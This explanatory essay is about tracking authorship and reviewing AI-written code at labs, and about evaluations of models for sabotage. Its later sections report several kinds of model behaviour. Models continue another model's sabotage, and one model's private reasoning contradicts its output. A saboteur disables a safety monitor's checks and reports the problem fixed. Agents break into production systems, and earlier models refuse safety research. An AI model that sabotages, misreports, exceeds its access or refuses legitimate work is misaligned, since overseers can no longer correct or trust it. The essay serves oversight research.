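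Learning that a person wrote the change would be more informative than learning that a model did, but detectors are bad at finding the human-written minority. If models wrote 90% of files, a detector that flags 48% of model-written files and 1% of human-written ones would leave more than half of all files unflagged, and models would have written about 83% of those.

A laboratory in this position can review every change as if a model had written it. Its reviewers would apply some unnecessary checks to the human-written tenth, but that is little extra work. Undetectable authorship is therefore a minor problem for routine code review there. Despite the average, though, people may still write most of the code in some parts of the codebase. In those parts, a model's involvement would be more surprising, so learning of it would give the reviewer more information.

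### Where authorship still matters

Authorship matters more when readers take a person's name on a piece of work as a sign that the person understands it, as the kernel maintainer did with Levin's patch. If a researcher signs a report that recommends releasing a new model, colleagues may also assume that the researcher worked through the analysis. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." A manager who relies on that employee's name needs to know how much of the work the employee understood.

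Knowing which model wrote a change can also help, even when reviewers already expect that a model wrote it. If people as a group and nine different agents each write a tenth of the changes, identifying the source of a change provides log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, of information. A reviewer could then check changes more carefully if they come from an agent that has recently made serious mistakes or a new one with no record.

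The reviewer may also be a model, and it may miss the same faults as the model that wrote the code. Anthropic estimates that its Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. But Anthropic says its engineers wrote that code and missed the bugs, so the estimate doesn't show how well Claude reviews code written by Claude.

Blind spots matter most when a laboratory relies on repeated reviews. If there are 90 serious bugs and a reviewer catches a third of them, 60 remain. A second, equally good reviewer that makes independent mistakes would leave 40, while a copy of the first that catches exactly the same bugs would still leave 60. How much different models' blind spots overlap is unknown, but some overlap is likely, since AI-generated reviews of the same paper resemble each other more than human reviews do. A laboratory that knew which model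 had written a change could choose a reviewer from a different model family, though different models may have learned the same habits.

Finally, a laboratory that finds a fault may need to trace the author's other work. If it merges 1,000 changes a day and discovers that one agent has been writing misleading tests for 60 days, any of 60,000 changes could be affected. Rechecking them all at 20 minutes each would take one person 20,000 hours, or about ten years of work. If the laboratory knows which tenth of the changes the agent wrote, rechecking those would take about one year.

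### Recording authorship instead of inferring it

A laboratory controls the tools its staff and agents use, so it can record who wrote a change when the change is made. The table compares three kinds of record.

| Record | What it can show | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Log of a model's session | The model's version, its instructions and the edits it made | It misses code that someone copied from another tool |
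| Separate identity for each agent | Which agent submitted a change | Agents may work through a person's account, and several model versions may share one identity |
| Signed commit | Which cryptographic key approved the commit, and whether anyone has altered it since | The owner of the key may not have written or read the code |

A signed commit is easy to mistake for evidence of authorship. If a developer pastes in a model's function and signs the commit, the signature is valid and correctly identifies who took responsibility for the function, but it doesn't show who wrote it. Levin could have signed his model-written patch in the same way. The signature is still useful for accountability, but the laboratory needs a session log to establish authorship.

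Mixed authorship complicates all three records. A single name on a commit is a poor description of who wrote the code when a person has rewritten half of an agent's lines, or when an agent has reorganised a file that a person wrote. Combining several commits into one before merging can also discard the separate names. Anthropic tracks authorship closely, but its attribution system still has gaps, so the absence of a model's name is weak evidence that a person wrote the code.

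Inside a laboratory, records of model use are better than detectors for most purposes. They can include the exact model and its instructions, they work on a three-line change, and they don't become less accurate when a new model writes differently. Detectors are more useful where nobody kept a record or authors don't declare their use of a model, as is usual in open-source projects and at conferences.

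A detector can also check how complete a laboratory's records are. If a detector with a hit rate of 48% and a false-alarm rate of 1% flags 20% of the files recorded as human-written, the formula for estimating the share of model-written reviews can be applied to those files. It gives a model-written share of (20 − 1)/(48 − 1), or about 40%. The laboratory would learn that its records miss a great deal of model-written code, even though the detector would fail to flag about half of it.

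### The load on reviewers

Even if a laboratory knew whether a person or a model wrote each change, it would still need enough people to review them all. At 20 minutes each, reviewing 1,000 changes a day takes about 333 hours, or about 42 people reviewing for eight hours each. If each person can review carefully for only five hours a day, the laboratory needs about 67 people. Having a second person read every change would double either number.

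Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Reviewing an eighth of the 1,000 changes would occupy only about five people. If those five had to review all 1,000, they would have less than two and a half minutes for each. However, the eightfold increase is in lines of code, so the number of separate changes may have grown more slowly.

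Research output has probably grown less than the volume of code. Kwa (2026) estimates from an eightfold increase in merged code that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output at Anthropic. The estimate assumes that the new lines are as good as the old ones and no wordier, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the analysis. If the estimate is right, reviewers may have much more code to read for each new research result.

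A laboratory can reduce the load by reading selectively. If 100 of the 1,000 changes affect important code, such as the programs that score safety tests, about four people could spend 20 minutes on each, or 12 to 13 people could spend an hour. This helps only if the selection is good, which reviewers could check by reading a random sample of the other 900 to estimate how often serious faults occur there.

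### Testing models for sabotage

A reviewer who finds a serious fault usually can't tell from the code whether a model introduced it on purpose. Researchers have therefore tested the models themselves, looking for behaviour that is hard to explain as a mistake.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave four Claude models the role of a research agent inside an AI company. Its paper, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, describes 297 scenarios in which the models had to complete a whole task without human help. The scenarios varied in the purpose and methods of the research, and in whether the research threatened the tested model's continued operation. Language models graded the transcripts, and people checked the results.

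None of the four models sabotaged the research unprompted. The graders flagged a few cases, but the people who read those cases attributed the flags to grading errors. The two newest models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never refused to help with safety research, whereas some earlier models often had.

AISI then tested what the models would do if they took over a task that another model had already begun to sabotage. They could report and correct the sabotage or continue it. This situation could arise in a laboratory where several models work on one project.

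| Model | Actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |

Mythos Preview also misrepresented its work more often than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. When it continued sabotage after a history that included reasoning about sabotage, its private reasoning disagreed with its visible output in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for the other two models. AISI does not know why. The result is a reason to check a model's changes directly rather than rely on its summary of them.

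The absence of spontaneous sabotage is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. All four models could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have recognised the tests and behaved differently. The scenarios also cover only some of the work models do in laboratories. If AISI ran each scenario once, finding no sabotage in 297 scenarios would rule out only rates above about 1%. Repeated runs would lower that limit for those scenarios, but not for others.

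Anthropic tested the opposite situation, in which some models really were saboteurs. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it. They then audited these three and two benign versions in a lightweight form of the company's usual check before release:

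1. An automated auditor ran about 2,100 conversations with the models, starting from about 700 different instructions.
2. It scored each conversation for worrying behaviour and wrote a summary report on each model.
3. A researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs had two hours to examine the results.

The researcher classified all five correctly, giving each saboteur a probability of sabotage above 97% and each benign model one below 50%. Coin tosses would get all five right about 3% of the time, so the score alone is modest evidence. The transcripts are stronger evidence. In one, a model asked to repair a crashing safety monitor disabled the monitor's checks and reported that it had fixed the problem. In another, a saboteur stated its hidden goal in its reasoning.

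The automated auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs on its own. It had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but lost this evidence when it averaged scores and summarised thousands of transcripts. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Human review was valuable here because software had first cut the reading to a manageable amount.

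Treutlein and colleagues did not test models trained to conceal sabotage, models that behave well whenever they recognise an audit, or models that only do slightly worse work than they could. The last kind would be much harder to catch, because each poor decision could be an honest mistake. When the researchers asked a model to look for subtle flaws that might indicate sabotage, it found some in the benign models' work too.

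An investigator would then have to compare averages over many tasks. If one model introduced serious faults in 3% of its changes and a comparable model did so in 2%, the investigator would need to check about 3,800 changes from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take roughly 2,500 hours at 20 minutes per change and require a reliable record of which model wrote each change. Even then, the difference might reflect ability rather than intent.

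AISI's tests cover newer models than the January audit, but Anthropic has since released others, including Claude Opus 5.5, which Mowshowitz mentions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR assessed overall risk and did not run another experiment on intent.

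Models can also do serious harm without trying to sabotage research. Park describes an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which a group of agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A test designed only to detect sabotage of safety work could miss agents that pursue an assigned task recklessly.

### Reading, rerunning and explaining

Reviewers who read every line can find faults that no test covers, without knowing who wrote the code. But even careful reviewers miss many faults, and neither people nor models reliably recognise sabotaged codebases, so hiring 42 reviewers would not guarantee keeping serious faults out. Line-by-line reading is most useful for a small amount of code whose errors would distort everything else, such as the code that decides whether an experiment succeeded.

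Rerunning experiments is easier to scale up, because models can now do much of the work. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. A rerun can expose an invented result, a missing file or a number that depends on luck. Short experiments are cheap to rerun, but large training runs may be prohibitively expensive.

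However, rerunning the same code also repeats its mistakes. Rerunning the program behind The AI Scientist's workshop paper would have reproduced the paper's misleading scores, because the training and test data overlapped. A stronger check is to write new code from the paper's description or test the conclusion on different data. Both take more work, and a model that writes the new code may repeat the original model's error.

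One of Anthropic's experiments shows why testing a result in a different setting matters. Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The experiment measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 in computing costs. But the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale production models. Rerunning the original experiment might have confirmed the 97% without revealing that limit.

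The third remedy is to require a person to explain the work, as STOC 2027 does with its author videos. This doesn't require detecting AI use. It also gives authors a reason to work through an argument they might otherwise submit unread, and as they explain each step, they may notice one that doesn't follow.

A good explanation does not prove that the work is correct, since an author can sincerely explain a false proof. A recorded video is also weaker evidence of understanding than answers to unexpected questions. A reviewer assigned six papers would need two to three hours to watch all the videos, before checking any proofs.

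A laboratory could not require a spoken explanation of every change. At five minutes each, explaining 1,000 changes a day would take about 83 hours of the speakers' time and as much of the listeners'. The laboratory could reasonably require explanations of the few results that determine what the company does next, such as a finding that a new model is safe to release. The presenter should be able to say what was measured, which checks a person or a different model repeated, and what evidence would change the conclusion.
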